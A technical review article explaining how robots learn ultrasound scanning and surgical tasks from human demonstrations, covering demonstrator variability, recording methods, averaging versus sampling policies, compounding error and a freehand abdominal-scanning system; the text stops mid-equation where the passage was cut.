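# Teaching medical robots by demonstration: how the skill of sonographers and surgeons shapes what the robot learns

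## How sonographers scan and how a robot learns from them

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstration, trains robots on recordings of people at work. Engineers record what a person's instruments sensed and what the person did at each moment. A program then uses the recordings to fit a rule, called a policy, that turns the robot's sensor readings into its next movement, so engineers don't have to write out the rules of the task. Much of the medical work concerns ultrasound scanning, and some concerns needle insertion and surgery. The people recorded, called demonstrators, are sonographers (specialists in ultrasound examination), doctors or surgeons. They differ in skill and habit, which makes the training data differ too.

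### From echoes to a standard plane

An ultrasound probe sends sound waves into the body and receives the echoes. The machine builds an image from the distribution and intensity of those echoes, which vary with the tissue (Qin, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions*). An ordinary probe images one thin slice of three-dimensional anatomy at a time, and Bi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Freehand Demonstrations to Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound*, point out that the images alone are not a reliable guide to movement out of that slice. Tilting the probe a few degrees can replace a clear view of the kidney with a different cross-section of it, or move the kidney out of view.

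Air reflects almost all ultrasound, so a gap under part of the probe leaves part of the image black. Sonographers close the gap with gel and pressure. But pressure also squashes soft tissue, which can change a structure's shape or make it measure smaller. The probe's angle matters because a surface square to the beam returns a strong echo to the probe, while a slanted one deflects much of the sound. Bone casts a shadow, so a rib can hide part of the kidney's outline. *UltraDP* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of robotic scanning of the carotid artery in the neck, notes that there are several ways to correct a blurred or partly black image, such as turning the probe, shifting it or pressing differently. Two competent sonographers can therefore correct the same bad image in different ways.

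Experienced sonographers usually begin an examination by looking at the patient's body for a landmark from which to start scanning. Bi and colleagues give the example of the lower tip of the breastbone for the liver and gallbladder. The sonographer then searches by watching the screen, moving the probe and maintaining its pressure with one hand while adjusting the machine's settings with the other. In the carotid scan that Chen and colleagues describe, the sonographer begins low on the neck with the artery in cross-section, then slides the probe up to where the artery divides in two, keeping it in the middle of the picture.

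Many examinations end at a standard plane, an agreed cross-section that makes measurements comparable. Napolitano, Donadono and colleagues (2016) list the conditions for one such plane, through the fetal head, in *Scientific basis for standardization of fetal head measurements by ultrasound*. The head must look oval and symmetrical, sit in the centre and fill at least 30% of the screen. The beam should meet it as close as possible to 90 degrees, and certain brain structures must appear in certain places. When the image meets these conditions, the sonographer freezes it, places measuring marks (calipers) on it and saves it. Sonographers have to acquire images and make a diagnosis at the same time, whereas in CT and MRI the two commonly happen at different times and places (von Haxthausen, Böttger and colleagues, 2021, *Medical Robotics for Ultrasound Imaging*).

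### How much the operator matters

Napolitano and colleagues tested how much two sonographers' measurements of the same fetus differ. In each of 100 pregnancies between 16 and 40 weeks, two sonographers scanned and measured independently, without seeing the results. For head circumference in one of the standard planes, the 95% limits of agreement were 4.87% either side of the average difference, so about 95% of the differences between paired measurements fell within that range. When the second sonographer only placed new calipers on the first one's saved image, the limits narrowed to 3.05%.

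Napolitano and colleagues divide the caliper spread by the total spread and attribute about 60% of the variability to the calipers. This probably understates how much the scanning contributes. If the sources of variation are independent, the squares of their spreads add, so the calipers account for about 39% of the variance. The other 61% or so comes from finding the plane and whatever else changed between the two scans. Variability may well be greater in ordinary clinics, because these sonographers were trained to a common standard and regularly audited, and the women were at low risk of complications.

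*Autonomous robotic ultrasound scanning system* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors by experience. Four senior and four junior doctors each scanned a phantom (an artificial neck) ten times and calculated the volume of its thyroid gland, which CT put at 34.5 mL. The seniors' averages were closer to the CT value, at 31.0 to 33.0 mL, against 26.8 to 29.7 mL for the juniors. Each senior's results also varied less from scan to scan, with standard deviations of 3–5% of the mean, against 7–13% for the juniors. But all eight doctors significantly underestimated the volume, and recruiting more seniors of the same kind would not fix that. Part of the error may come from the formula they all used, which multiplies height, width and thickness by a fixed factor, rather than from their technique.

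Sonographers' yes-or-no findings also vary. In *Carotid artery calcifications on panoramic radiographs are associated with vascular disease severity*, six calibrated sonographers with 4 to 20 years' experience scanned and rescanned the same people for carotid plaque. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A poor scan may come from clumsy handling of the probe, a failure to recognise what is on the screen, or a bad decision about when to stop. *A multiple-perspective approach for the assessment and learning of ultrasound skills*, the summary of a doctoral dissertation, separates the first two into motor skill, which is coordinating the probe with the picture, and visual-cognitive skill, which is interpreting the picture. These skills may not improve together. In *Efficacy of a certified modular ultrasound curriculum*,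 anaesthetists on a training course learned more theory and became faster at the hands-on tasks, but got no better at keeping a needle in view or identifying the right anatomy.

Dexterity alone seems to be a weak guide to competence. A systematic review, *Unravelling the skillset of point-of-care ultrasound*, found four papers on the relation between the two. One linked a measure of how jerkily the hand moves to expertise in obstetric scanning, and the other three found no significant relation between dexterity tests and competence. The smoothness of a probe's path is easy to compute from a recording, but on this evidence it does not reliably indicate a good scan.

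Deciding when to stop is a separate skill. Qin and colleagues list finding the target, regulating the force, accepting an image and completing the scan as separate parts of the workflow. If a slice is slightly slanted, a sonographer with loose standards saves it, while a stricter one keeps searching. This skill is hard to teach a robot because a recording shows when the demonstrator stopped but not why.

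### From recordings to a policy

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, give the usual definition of a demonstration as a sequence of pairs, each made up of a state and the action taken in it. For a patient under a probe "observation" is the better word than "state", because no set of sensors captures everything about the body. One demonstration with $T$ moments is then

$$\tau = \{(o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)\}$$

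where $o_t$ is what the sensors recorded at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is what the demonstrator did. In the carotid recordings of Chen and colleagues, $o_t$ consists of the ultrasound image, a colour-and-depth picture from a camera on the robot arm, the position and orientation of the probe, and the contact force and torque. The action $a_t$ is the change in the probe's position and orientation up to the next moment, together with the force and torque. The demonstrator issues no commands in such a recording. The "action" is simply what the probe did next.

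A policy $\pi_\theta$ is a function from observations to actions, usually a neural network, with adjustable numbers $\theta$. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, picks the numbers that make the policy's predictions match the demonstrators' actions as closely as possible over all $N$ demonstrations:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}) - a_{i,t} \right\rVert^2$$

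The squared distance is one common choice among several. Li et al. and Chen et al. both train a newer kind of model, the diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement. This model also learns to reproduce the demonstrator's actions.

The formula measures only how closely the robot matches the demonstrator. It has no term for image quality, patient comfort or whether the plane is correct, so a demonstrator's bad habits count as correct in training. The sum also covers only situations that demonstrators met, and a robot's small mistakes can lead it into others, a problem known as compounding error.

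The main alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries out movements and learns to favour those that score well on a reward function, a measure of how desirable the result is. Bi and colleagues call this impractical on patients. The method needs many attempts, the early ones are bad, and each would press a probe against a person. Researchers therefore tend to use simulators. *SonoGym* (2025), for example, generates artificial ultrasound from real patients' CT scans and supports training by both trial and error and imitation. But Bi and colleagues see substantial differences between simulated and real ultrasound, and a robot trained in simulation has to handle them before it is useful.

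Hand-written rules have different weaknesses. Chen and colleagues remark that settings suited to an overweight man may not work for a slim woman, and sonographers make many fine adjustments that they would struggle to put into words. Imitation avoids both problems, but it makes the robot dependent on the sonographer. The sonographer only has to scan, and the volunteer has a more or less normal examination during data collection.

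### Three ways to record a scan

The robot also depends on the recording equipment. Li and colleagues express this by passing the person's own way of acting, $\pi_H$, through a modifier $\phi_x$ that stands for the recording method $x$:

$$(s, a) \sim \phi_x(\pi_H(s), \rho)$$

Here $\rho$ describes how the world responds to an action. Their example of such a modifier is a joystick. It makes straight lines easy to draw, so the recordings will contain more of them than if the person had drawn by hand.

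In **freehand recording**, the sonographer scans without a robot, using a real probe fitted with extra sensors. In Bi and colleagues' device, an optical tracker follows a marker on the probe's housing, a force sensor sits between the housing and the probe, and a small camera watches the skin around the contact point. This method is closest to normal work and records image, movement and force together. But the housing changes the grip and presumably the weight of the tool, and anyone who blocks the tracker's line of sight spoils the data. Bi and colleagues filled in short interruptions and discarded recordings in which the tracking failed.

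Cheaper equipment captures less of the probe's movement. In *Contact-Adaptive Robotic Ultrasound Probe Control for Tissue Exploration and Continuous Task-Relevant Visualization*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) clamped a small motion sensor to the probe and used no tracker. The sensor measured rotation to within about 2.5 degrees, but its estimate of position drifted by 6.3 mm in five seconds, so they left sideways and forward movement out of their controller. They also found that the ultrasound image lagged about 200 milliseconds behind the hand, so without a correction the data would pair each movement with an outdated image.

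In **hand-guided recording**, the sonographer moves the robot arm by hand. Chen and colleagues had sonographers lead the end of the arm along the neck while a controller helped keep the probe in contact. A good scan took about 30 seconds, less than half the time needed without the controller's help. It is convenient to record on the same arm that will later do the scanning, but the controller supplies some of the force, so the recording doesn't show exactly how hard those sonographers press when they scan alone.

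In **teleoperated recording**, the clinician steers the arm from a separate device, so the recording captures the commands themselves and the clinician's hands stay off the arm. *DAISS* (2026) uses this method for a robot that holds the probe with one arm and a needle with the other, and reports that the policy can learn "personalized expert strategies", meaning one person's ways of working. Some of the remote examination systems that von Haxthausen and colleagues review return a sense of force to the clinician's hand, and others do not. In two of them, MELODY and TOURS, the distant expert controls only the tilt and rotation of the probe while an assistant beside the patient moves it over the skin, so a recording of the expert would not include that movement.

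Two comparisons on workbench tasks, without patients, suggest how large these effects are. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot by hand-guiding, joystick and gesture. Touching a measuring point with a probe took an average of 19.5 seconds by hand-guiding and 39.2 seconds by joystick, and the joystick paths were in separate segments. When the robot replayed the recordings, the success rates were close, at 83.0% for hand-guiding and 80.3% for the joystick. On the easiest task, picking up a peg, the joystick did better than hand-guiding.

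Li and colleagues went further and trained policies on the data. One person gave 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks. Hand-guided data produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but did worse for pressing down the pump of a hand-sanitiser bottle. The researchers had no force sensor, so the data recorded where the arm was but not how hard it pushed. Because ultrasound depends on contact, a hand-guided scan without force measurement may not capture the pressure that keeps the image visible.

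Hand-guided and teleoperated recordings also limit which robots can use the learned model. According to *Hardware-Agnostic Imitation Learning Method for Autonomous Ultrasound Scanning Addressing Physical Deployment Discrepancies*, existing systems typically collect the data and reproduce the skill on the same arm, so other arms cannot reuse the model.

### Who counts as an expert

In the mathematics of imitation learning, the "expert" is whoever produced the data. Medical papers use the word as if it conveyed more about the demonstrator, but often it does not. Bi and colleagues refer to expert demonstrations throughout but give neither the number of demonstrators nor their qualifications. Chen and colleagues specify "two certified sonographers", though a certificate sets a minimum standard and does not measure how well someone scans. Jeong and colleagues made all their recordings with a single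 operator working on a phantom.

Years of practice are the other usual measure of skill, but a loose one. In one passage, Lin and colleagues define experts as doctors with more than five years of thyroid ultrasound experience and non-experts as those with less than three. In another, experts have over four years and non-experts up to four. The non-experts were working doctors who had finished a three-year residency and reviewed the thyroid scans of about 600 patients a year, compared with about 800 for the experts. In another study, a "non-expert" might be a student who has never held a probe.

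*Exploring the dynamics of ultrasound training in medical education*, a review, holds that competence is partly subjective and that one set technique is not enough to judge it, so experienced assessors need to watch the person scan many patients of different builds. None of the robot studies above reports assessing its demonstrators this way. Expertise also includes practice with the recording device. The demonstrator in Li and colleagues' experiment had never used any of the three methods and practised each equally, to keep the comparison fair. A sonographer with twenty years of scanning experience may be a beginner with a joystick, and the demonstrations the robot learns from will reflect that inexperience.

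All this makes results hard to interpret. When a robot scans badly and its demonstrators are described only as "experts", a reader cannot tell whether the fault lies in their scanning, the recording or the learning. And if the same experts judge that a robot scans well, they would not notice an error they all share, as when eight doctors all measured the same gland as too small.

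## How differences between demonstrators enter a learned policy

Research teams often train one policy on a dataset that combines recordings from several sonographers. Ordinary behaviour cloning does not account for who made each recording. When sonographers respond to the same image in different ways, the robot's behaviour depends on how the training method combines their responses, and the robot may make a movement that none of them would make.

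### What the pooled data contain

Take a single situation $o$, say a kidney with a rib's shadow across it. Call each recorded moment a frame, and let $n_k(o)$ be the number of frames that demonstrator $k$ contributed in that situation. That person's share of the data there is

$$w_k(o) = \frac{n_k(o)}{\sum_j n_j(o)}$$

Now pick one of these frames at random. It comes from demonstrator $k$ with probability $w_k(o)$, and the action in it follows that person's habits, which a probability distribution $p_k(a \mid o)$ can describe. So the actions in the pooled data have the distribution

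$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_k w_k(o)\, p_k(a \mid o)$$

This is a mixture of the demonstrators' policies, and it is the only thing behaviour cloning can fit. In *VILD*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) write a similar formula with one fixed weight per demonstrator. They conclude that existing methods learn a policy that "averages over decisions of all demonstrators", which is a problem when some of them are amateurs.

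In practice, demonstrators contribute unequal shares of the training data even if they all perform the same number of scans. Recording equipment typically saves frames at a fixed rate, so a sonographer who takes 90 seconds over a scan contributes three times as many frames as one who takes 30. The shares also vary with the situation. A skilled sonographer rarely loses sight of the artery, so most of the frames in which it is out of view will come from less skilled colleagues, and the robot will learn how to find it again mainly from them.

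### Averaging and sampling

A policy trained on squared error has to give one action $c$ for each situation. Write $\mu(o)$ for the mean of the recorded actions there. The expected error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-c)^2 \mid o\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(a-\mu(o))^2 \mid o\right] + (\mu(o)-c)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first part is the spread of the demonstrators' actions, which does not depend on $c$. The second part is zero when $c = \mu(o)$. So the best policy under this training returns the mean action, $\mu(o) = \sum_k w_k(o)\,\mu_k(o)$, where $\mu_k(o)$ is demonstrator $k$'s average action.

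Suppose three sonographers are about to place the probe on similar patients. One presses with 4 N and supplies 60% of the frames, the second presses with 5 N and supplies 30%, and the third presses with 12 N and supplies 10%. The trained policy presses with

$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 12 = 5.1 \text{ N}$$

The mean of 5.1 N is close to the force two of the sonographers use, though none of them presses with exactly that force. Without the third sonographer, the mean would be 4.3 N. Training on absolute error would return the median instead, 4 N, and the third sonographer would have no influence.

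Diffusion and flow policies, often called generative policies, produce an action by starting from random noise. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, write out the training of a flow policy. The program takes a recorded action $a$, some random noise $z$ and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and blends them into $I_t = ta + (1-t)z$. A network $b_\theta$ then learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

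$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left\lVert b_\theta(I_t, t, o) - (a - z)\right\rVert^2$$

The network is again trained with squared error, so it still learns an average, but only over the recorded actions that could have produced that particular blend. When the blend is close to one sonographer's technique, nearly all of those actions are that sonographer's, so the learned direction leads toward that technique. To act, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the learned directions in small steps, so different draws can end at different techniques. *MARS Policy* (2026) attributes the ability to produce several kinds of action to this random start.

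A sampling policy that fits the mixture exactly would therefore choose 12 N at about one first contact in ten. If it senses contact force, it may well keep pressing that hard afterwards, because only the third sonographer's recordings contain readings of 12 N. The averaging policy never presses with 12 N, but it presses slightly too hard on everyone if 4 N is the right force.

Averaging does far more damage in a second invented case, where a rib blocks the view. In half the demonstrations, the sonographer tilts the probe 20 degrees one way to see around the rib, and in the other half, 20 degrees the other way. Either tilt works, but the mean is $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times (-20) = 0$ degrees, which points the beam straight at the rib. A sampling policy picks one of the two tilts and so avoids the rib.

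Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested how policies learn from demonstrations of two different techniques, using a surgical robot and an abdominal phantom. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel without touching a marked spot that stood for a tumour or other delicate tissue. There was a safe place to grasp on each side of the spot, and the team recorded 45 demonstrations for each. A policy that predicted a single action averaged the two and failed in all 20 of its trials. Another type of policy learned during training to grasp on only one side, and did much better, succeeding in 85% of its trials.

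Sampling can also fail, because a network tends to turn similar noise into similar actions. Noise that lies between the regions for two techniques can therefore produce an action partway between them. Datres and colleagues show mathematically that a network must change its output sharply there to cover many separate techniques cleanly. In their simulated navigation tasks, flow and diffusion policies succeeded in 94% and 100% of attempts when there were two routes around the obstacles. With sixteen routes, the policies still found nearly all of them but succeeded in only 41–49% of attempts. *MOSS* (2026) also notes that separate behaviours can become entangled or collapse in such policies.

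Making a sampling policy repeatable can also bring the average back. Pan and colleagues made flow policies repeatable by setting the starting noise to zero, with little loss of performance on their tasks. In the rib example, this would fail. The two tilts are equally common and equally far from zero, so their effects cancel at the midpoint, and an accurately trained policy would stay at 0 degrees.

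It is less clear how often any of this happens in real datasets. Pan and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on 28 robot benchmarks, using the same network designs for both, and flow policies clearly did better on only a handful. On three tasks they averaged 64 sampled actions at each decision, which should have ruined any policy that held several distinct techniques, but success fell only from 97% to 95%, from 99% to 97% and from 80% to 76%. They think this is probably because the data are sparse. Observations have so many dimensions that two demonstrations rarely show conflicting actions in nearly the same situation, and the policy can switch techniques according to small differences in what it senses.

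Ultrasound images also have many dimensions, so if each sonographer scans different patients, a network might associate each sonographer's technique with how those patients' images look. The robot would then copy whichever sonographer had scanned a similar patient, rather than averaging the group's techniques or sampling fairly from them. The two worked examples apply to plentiful, overlapping data, and a policy trained on a small dataset may behave less predictably.

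### Random error, style and shared bias

The 12 N force in the first example could be a slip, a legitimate technique or a bad habit, and each should be handled differently. Random error varies each time. Style is a choice between equally good alternatives, such as the two tilts around the rib. Shared bias is a fault the demonstrators have in common. Tangkaratt and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating demonstrators who are equally good but behave differently from those who differ in quality.

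For random error and shared bias a small calculation shows what recording more people can achieve. Suppose there is one ideal force $a^*$, and demonstrator $i$ presses with

$$a_i = a^* + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the shared bias and $e_i$ is that person's own error, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of everyone else's. The average of $m$ demonstrators misses the ideal by $b + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i e_i$. Squaring this and taking the expectation removes the cross terms, because independent errors with mean zero cancel on average, and leaves

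$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar a - a^*)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

If the demonstrators share a bias of 2 N and their own errors have a standard deviation of 3 N, one person's typical (root-mean-square) error is 3.6 N. Averaging nine people reduces it to 2.2 N, but adding more people can't reduce it below 2 N. Recruiting from a single department may increase the shared bias $b$, because colleagues who trained together are likely to share habits.

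It also matters whether the additional data come from new people or from more scans by the same ones. Someone who always presses 1 N harder than colleagues do will show that habit in every recording. If habits vary between people with variance $\sigma_P^2$, and each person's scans vary around that habit with variance $\sigma_S^2$, then $m$ people with $r$ scans each give

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{mr}$$

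More scans per person shrink only the last term. A team with a single demonstrator can record for months without reducing the middle one.

These formulas describe a policy that averages the demonstrators' actions. A policy that samples from those actions will press like one randomly chosen demonstrator, so its expected squared error is $b^2 + \sigma^2$ however many people the team records. But it handles differences in style much better. In the rib example, no single action is ideal, and adding demonstrators only brings an averaging policy closer to 0 degrees.

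### When a robot can do better than its teachers

The averaging formula shows that a robot can outperform everyone who taught it if the demonstrators are equally skilled, share little bias and make independent errors. This can fail when their skill is unequal. If two unbiased sonographers contribute equally and their independent errors have standard deviations of 1 N and 5 N, the average has a variance of $(1 + 25)/4 = 6.5$, compared with 1 for the better sonographer alone. Some methods therefore try to estimate each demonstrator's expertise and weight the data accordingly, as a later section explains.

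In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with chess. They trained networks to predict the next move in human games from an online chess site, and limited each training set to players below a certain rating (a score of playing strength). The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

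The gain depended on how the network chose its moves. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally in every position and the network reproduces their mixture exactly. Its expected score is then the average of their scores:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the highest value in it, so a network that samples from the mixture never beats its best teacher. This proof assumes the equal shares. If each player appeared mainly in positions they handled well, plain sampling might do better than any of them. The networks improved when the researchers lowered the "temperature", which makes common moves more likely and rare ones less likely. Near zero, the network always plays the move it rates most probable, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

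The vote removes blunders that only a few players make. For the network trained on the weakest players, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The researchers think the third network did not improve because stronger players choose more similar moves. A 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one.

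In the force example, a majority vote would give 4 N and discard the third sonographer's 12 N. That is an improvement if 12 N was a mistake, but if the patients were large and only the third sonographer pressed hard enough to see the kidney, the vote removes the one correct technique. A vote also needs actions that fall into clear groups, as chess moves do, but no two people press with exactly the same force.

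A robot can therefore be more consistent than its demonstrators when their mistakes differ and most of them get each situation right. It can't remove a mistake that most of them make, because nothing in the recordings identifies it as a mistake. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues likewise describe their result as removing errors, not as evidence that a network can find solutions beyond those of its teachers.

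### Small errors that grow

So far each situation has stood alone. During a scan, though, every movement affects the next image, which makes compounding error possible. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical result on this problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a situation the expert would meet. Then the total cost $J$ satisfies

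$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. The reasoning is short. The chance of making at least one mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$, and one mistake can at worst spoil all $T$ steps, which gives $T \times T\epsilon$.

If a robot makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong, the bound for a 30-second scan ($T = 300$) is an average of 9 spoiled steps, or 3% of the scan. For a five-minute scan ($T = 3{,}000$), it is 900 steps, or 30%. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to examples where errors do grow quadratically.

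Their method, DAgger, can slow this growth. The robot carries out the task with its current policy, and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it gets into. The program adds these examples to the data and trains the policy again. The extra cost then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. As with reinforcement learning, the drawback for ultrasound is that a half-trained robot has to scan a person or a phantom.

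The classical bound counts actions as right or wrong, which suits a chess move or a key press. A probe's position and force are continuous, so a learned policy is nearly always off by a little. Counted this way it is wrong at every step, $\epsilon$ is close to 1, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the errors instead. They found problems in which the error during execution is at least

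$$C \cdot \min\left\{1.05^{\,T}\,\epsilon_n,\; \text{a fixed limit}\right\}$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error on the expert's own situations after $n$ demonstrations and $C$ is a constant. After 100 steps, $1.05^{T}$ is already about 130. (The 1.05 belongs to their constructed example and is not an estimate for any real robot.)

The result is surprising because it holds under favourable conditions. The expert is consistent, and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The construction uses two systems that need different corrections for drift in a certain direction. The expert never drifts that way, so the recordings from the two systems look the same. The learner has to guess which correction to use, and any smooth rule that matches the recordings makes the drift grow in at least one of the systems.

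The result covers policies whose actions depend smoothly on the current situation alone, with at most a fixed amount of noise added. In simulations of such a system, policies trained on squared error drifted badly. Diffusion policies did better, and they improved further when they carried out four or eight actions per observation. During training, the squared-error policy's predictions of the expert's actions kept improving while its performance on the task got worse. A low prediction error on held-out recordings is therefore weak evidence that a robot scans well.

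Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable, recordings of the expert alone can fail with any learning method. In their example, the error doubles at every step. It isn't obvious whether a probe on skin is stable. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, argue that a robot arm is stable in this sense when a low-level controller holds it to commanded positions, and they prove that carrying out long enough sequences of actions then prevents the error from growing exponentially. But the examination can still be unstable when the arm is stable, because a probe that slides off the artery will not drift back by itself. A robot that completes a sequence before checking its sensors also reacts late if the patient moves.

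### What flawless demonstrations leave out

Both the classical bound and the newer results point to a weakness in very good demonstrations. A sonographer who keeps the artery centered in the image for the whole scan produces no frames with the artery at the edge. The robot will eventually let the artery drift to the edge, and it will have no example of how to bring it back. The problem is worst for tilts and shifts out of the imaging plane, where the image gives little information about how to correct the probe's position.

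One remedy, from Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the recordings include corrections. They prove that a fixed level of noise can be enough to prevent exponential growth in the error, without going back to the expert after each round of training. In a simulated running task, enough noise improved the policy about as much as more elaborate methods that do go back to the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues find that plain behaviour cloning also works if the expert's data cover the surrounding situations densely enough, and their bound on the error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The disturbances would have to be small on a patient, and a phantom may be a better place for larger ones.

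Demonstrators of moderate skill create disturbances without anyone having to add them. Their scatter takes them into more situations, and their recordings show how they recover. (The needle-picking experiments below include a recovery from a failed grasp.) This partly offsets the harm that scatter does to the average action. However, the same recordings also contain the mistakes that made the recoveries necessary, and plain cloning copies these too. An expert correcting an artificial disturbance gives cleaner data, because the expert did not choose the error and the correction is skilled.

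### Decisions based on things the robot does not sense

Demonstrators also differ, from each other and from one patient to the next, because they respond to things that the equipment doesn't record. Datres and colleagues list such hidden factors among the reasons why a dataset can show several actions for the same observation. If $h$ stands for what the sonographer knows and the robot does not sense, the recorded actions follow

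$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_h p(h \mid o)\, p(a \mid o, h)$$

This has the same form as the mixture of demonstrators, and it arises even if there is only one of them.

Suppose a sonographer asks each patient whether the area is tender, then presses with 3 N on the half who say yes and 9 N on the rest. The recording contains images, positions and forces but no conversation. A policy that averages the demonstrations presses with 6 N on everyone, which is too hard for the tender patients and perhaps too light for a clear image in the others. A policy that samples from the demonstrations uses each force half the time, so it presses with 9 N on half of the tender patients.

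The recorded actions form two groups of equal size, just as in the rib example. But either tilt was acceptable for any patient, whereas only one of these forces is right for a given patient. A policy that represents both groups perfectly therefore solves the rib problem but can still apply the wrong force.

Skill can make the conflict worse. A careless sonographer who presses with 6 N on every patient produces consistent data that are easy to imitate. A careful one adjusts the force according to patients' answers, so the data look erratic if the program has no access to those answers. Any method that rates demonstrators by their consistency could therefore rate the careless one higher.

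If the policy senses the current contact force, it may also use that force as a stand-in for the missing information. Force usually changes little from one frame to the next, so the policy can predict the next value well by repeating the current one. Its training error will be low, but it will have learned almost nothing about how hard to press on a new patient, and it may keep whatever force it started with. Recording more sonographers would not correct this, but recording the patient's answer would at least give the policy a way to distinguish the 3 N cases from the 9 N ones.

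## Abdominal scanning learned from freehand demonstrations

The many choices a research team makes between recording a sonographer and running a robot affect how much of the sonographer's behaviour the robot copies. In October 2026 Bi and colleagues published a system that learned four scans from freehand recordings. It finds standard planes of the left kidney, the gallbladder and the liver, and follows the radial artery from the wrist to the elbow.

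### From the sonographer's hand to a training example

The sonographer scans with the probe described earlier, which carries a tracking marker, a force sensor and a small camera. The same device later bolts onto the robot arm, so the camera has the same view of the skin and the force passes through the same parts in both cases.

The tracker follows the marker, but the robot has to control the tip of the probe. To find the offset between them, the team mounts the device on the robot once. A standard calibration gives the marker's pose (position and orientation) relative to the end of the arm, and the design drawings give the rest. Multiplying the two transformations gives the one they need:

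$${}^{P}T_{M} = {}^{P}T_{E}\;{}^{E}T_{M}$$

where $M$ is the marker, $E$ the end of the arm and $P$ the probe tip. The team also subtracts the weight of the probe and its holder from the force readings. Otherwise, tilting the device would look like a change in pressure.

A program then pairs each ultrasound frame with the pose, force and camera picture recorded closest to it in time. This does not correct for a delay inside the ultrasound machine, such as the lag that Jeong and colleagues measured with a wireless probe. The delay probably matters less here, because the robot uses the same machine, so its images would arrive equally late.

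Next, the team trims each recording to remove the moments when the probe makes or loses contact with the skin. This leaves cleaner images but removes every example of a sonographer setting the probe down. The robot can't learn this step from the demonstrations, so hand-written rules control it.

Someone also marks the earliest frame in each recording at which the scan could have ended. The recording itself shows when the sonographer stopped but not why. If a perfectionist spends another five seconds improving an adequate view, the mark still falls before those five seconds. The robot's standard for stopping therefore comes largely from the annotator rather than the sonographer, and Bi and colleagues do not identify the annotator.

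Finally, the program expresses every pose relative to the first one. Liver and gallbladder scans start at the lower tip of the breastbone, kidney scans on the back over the lowest thoracic vertebra (T12), and artery scans at the wrist. If ${}^{G}T_{A}$ is the starting pose, or anchor, and ${}^{G}T_{P_t}$ the pose at time $t$, the policy works with

$${}^{A}T_{P_t} = \left({}^{G}T_{A}\right)^{-1}\,{}^{G}T_{P_t}$$

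Here $G$ is the measurement frame, which is the tracker's frame during recording and the robot's during use. Changing the frame multiplies both poses by the same transformation $S$, which cancels because $(S\,T_A)^{-1}(S\,T_P) = T_A^{-1}T_P$. The policy can therefore use recordings made without a robot, wherever the bed stood. However, the relative poses all depend on the first placement, so if a demonstrator starts 2 cm too low, every later pose in that recording is off by the same amount relative to the true landmark.

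### How the flow policy turns a recording into movement

At each update, the policy receives the three most recent sets of observations. Each contains an ultrasound image, a camera image, the relative pose and the force perpendicular to the skin. The policy then plans 16 poses, about half a second of motion. The robot executes the first eight, and the policy plans again using updated observations.

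The planning method comes from *Streaming Flow Policy* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary flow policy has to finish its calculation before the robot can move. Streaming Flow Policy starts from the robot's current pose instead of random noise, and each step of its calculation produces a pose that the robot can move to immediately. On a simulated pushing task with image input, it took 8.8 milliseconds per action, compared with 127.2 for a standard diffusion policy, which scored slightly higher (87.0% against 83.9%).

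In training, the program picks a short stretch of a demonstration and a moment $j$ within it. Call the demonstrator's pose at that moment $\xi_j$ and the rate at which it was changing $\dot\xi_j$. The program displaces the pose by a small random amount, giving $\tilde x_j = \xi_j + \sigma_0\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict the velocity

$$v_j^{*} = \dot\xi_j - k\,(\tilde x_j - \xi_j)$$

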